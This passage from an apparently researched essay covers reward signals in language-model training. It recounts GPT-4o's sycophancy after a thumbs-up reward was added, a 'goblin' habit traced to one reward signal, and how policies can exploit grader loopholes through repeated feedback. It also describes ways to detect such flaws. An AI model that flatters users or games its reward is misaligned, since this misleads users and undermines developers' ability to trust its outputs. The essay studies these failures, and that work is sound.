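The learned part of a grader can still do harm. *FLOORA* (2026), which trained models for architectural design, compared programmatic rewards with and without a reward model. Adding the reward model seemed to improve the designs only when both it and the policy were large enough, and it may have made smaller models worse.

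Google also mixes the two kinds of grader. Its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three sources of reward: weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and known answers to mathematics problems. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's later training as similar, apart from a new mode for reasoning before answering. Google evidently found averaged reward models worth using, but neither report measures how well these models resist exploitation.

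### The signal that made GPT-4o flatter people

OpenAI has published more about what went wrong. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding flattery back. OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen:

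| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User ratings | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Combined, with 20% weight on ratings | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Combined, with 40% weight on ratings | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Neither grader changes between the last two rows, but the flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once the ratings get more than a third of the weight.

The case is a warning about adding graders, even diverse ones. The ratings came from people using the product, so their errors probably differed from those of the main reward. But the ratings consistently favoured agreeable answers, and averaging passes on such a bias in proportion to the weight the ratings are given. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*,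 thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but OpenAI measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a signal that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that could have shown whether they were right, and it released the update anyway.

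Once the problem was clear, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday night after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

### The signal that rewarded goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a stranger habit to a single reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors, and that the increase continued in later models. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional style for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in all other responses.

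To find the cause, OpenAI took answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared the scores each reward signal gave them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Google's engineers use their debugging window in a similar way. Keeping rewards separate can help developers find a fault that combining them does not prevent.

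OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but by then the habit had spread. The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Training can carry a style from one setting to another, and developers can spread it further by using a model's answers as examples in later training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

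Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count. If a reward signal had favoured answers that sounded slightly too confident, no single word would have revealed the problem, and employees might not have noticed it.

### Access to the grader

A policy in training can get far more feedback from its grader than a site owner gets from a search engine. At each step of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the grader scored 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, that makes 5.3 million scores. A site owner who changed a page every week and checked its ranking would make 52 observations in a year.

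The policy's feedback is also much cleaner. DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1 point while the rest score 0, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. The calculation would be the same if those four had scored through a loophole instead. A site owner can't enter 16 versions of one page in the same search and see a score for each. Spammers with thousands of hacked sites come closer, but they still see only rankings.

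Knowing the criteria seems to matter less than this repeated feedback. In *GRACE-DS* (2026), AI agents were told to maximise their reward on data-science tasks and, in some cases, were shown the criteria. Their reward rose only marginally, and their work did worse on hidden tests. The agents were not trained on the resulting scores. Google can limit such feedback, but a developer who does so gives up the training signal.

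### Control over the optimiser

Developers have an advantage over Google because they run both the grader and the optimiser. Google can change what it rewards, but it can't pause spammers while it does so or make them forget what worked before. A developer can stop training, replace the grader and restart from an earlier policy. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1-Zero at $202,000 in processor rental, so a large company could afford to repeat a run of that size.

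To know when to stop, developers need a sign that quality has peaked, and the training judge's score doesn't provide one. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that score was highest at or near the end, even when the three stronger judges' scores had peaked much earlier.

One proposed test needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and researchers compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to do what the rubric asks, the two probabilities move closer together. When they stop converging, the policy has probably stopped improving. In every run, the two probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. But the test treats answers written with the rubric as the ideal, so it can't detect a flaw in the rubric. With the stronger training judge, the probabilities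 kept converging until the end of the run, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

Developers can catch a flaw in the rubric with a separate grader that doesn't use the rubric and is kept out of training. They can also train two policies on rewards that differ in only one signal and compare the results. Outside researchers never had such a comparison for Google's link penalties.

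Going back to an earlier policy doesn't always undo the damage, because the developer may still train on examples that the discarded policy wrote. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.
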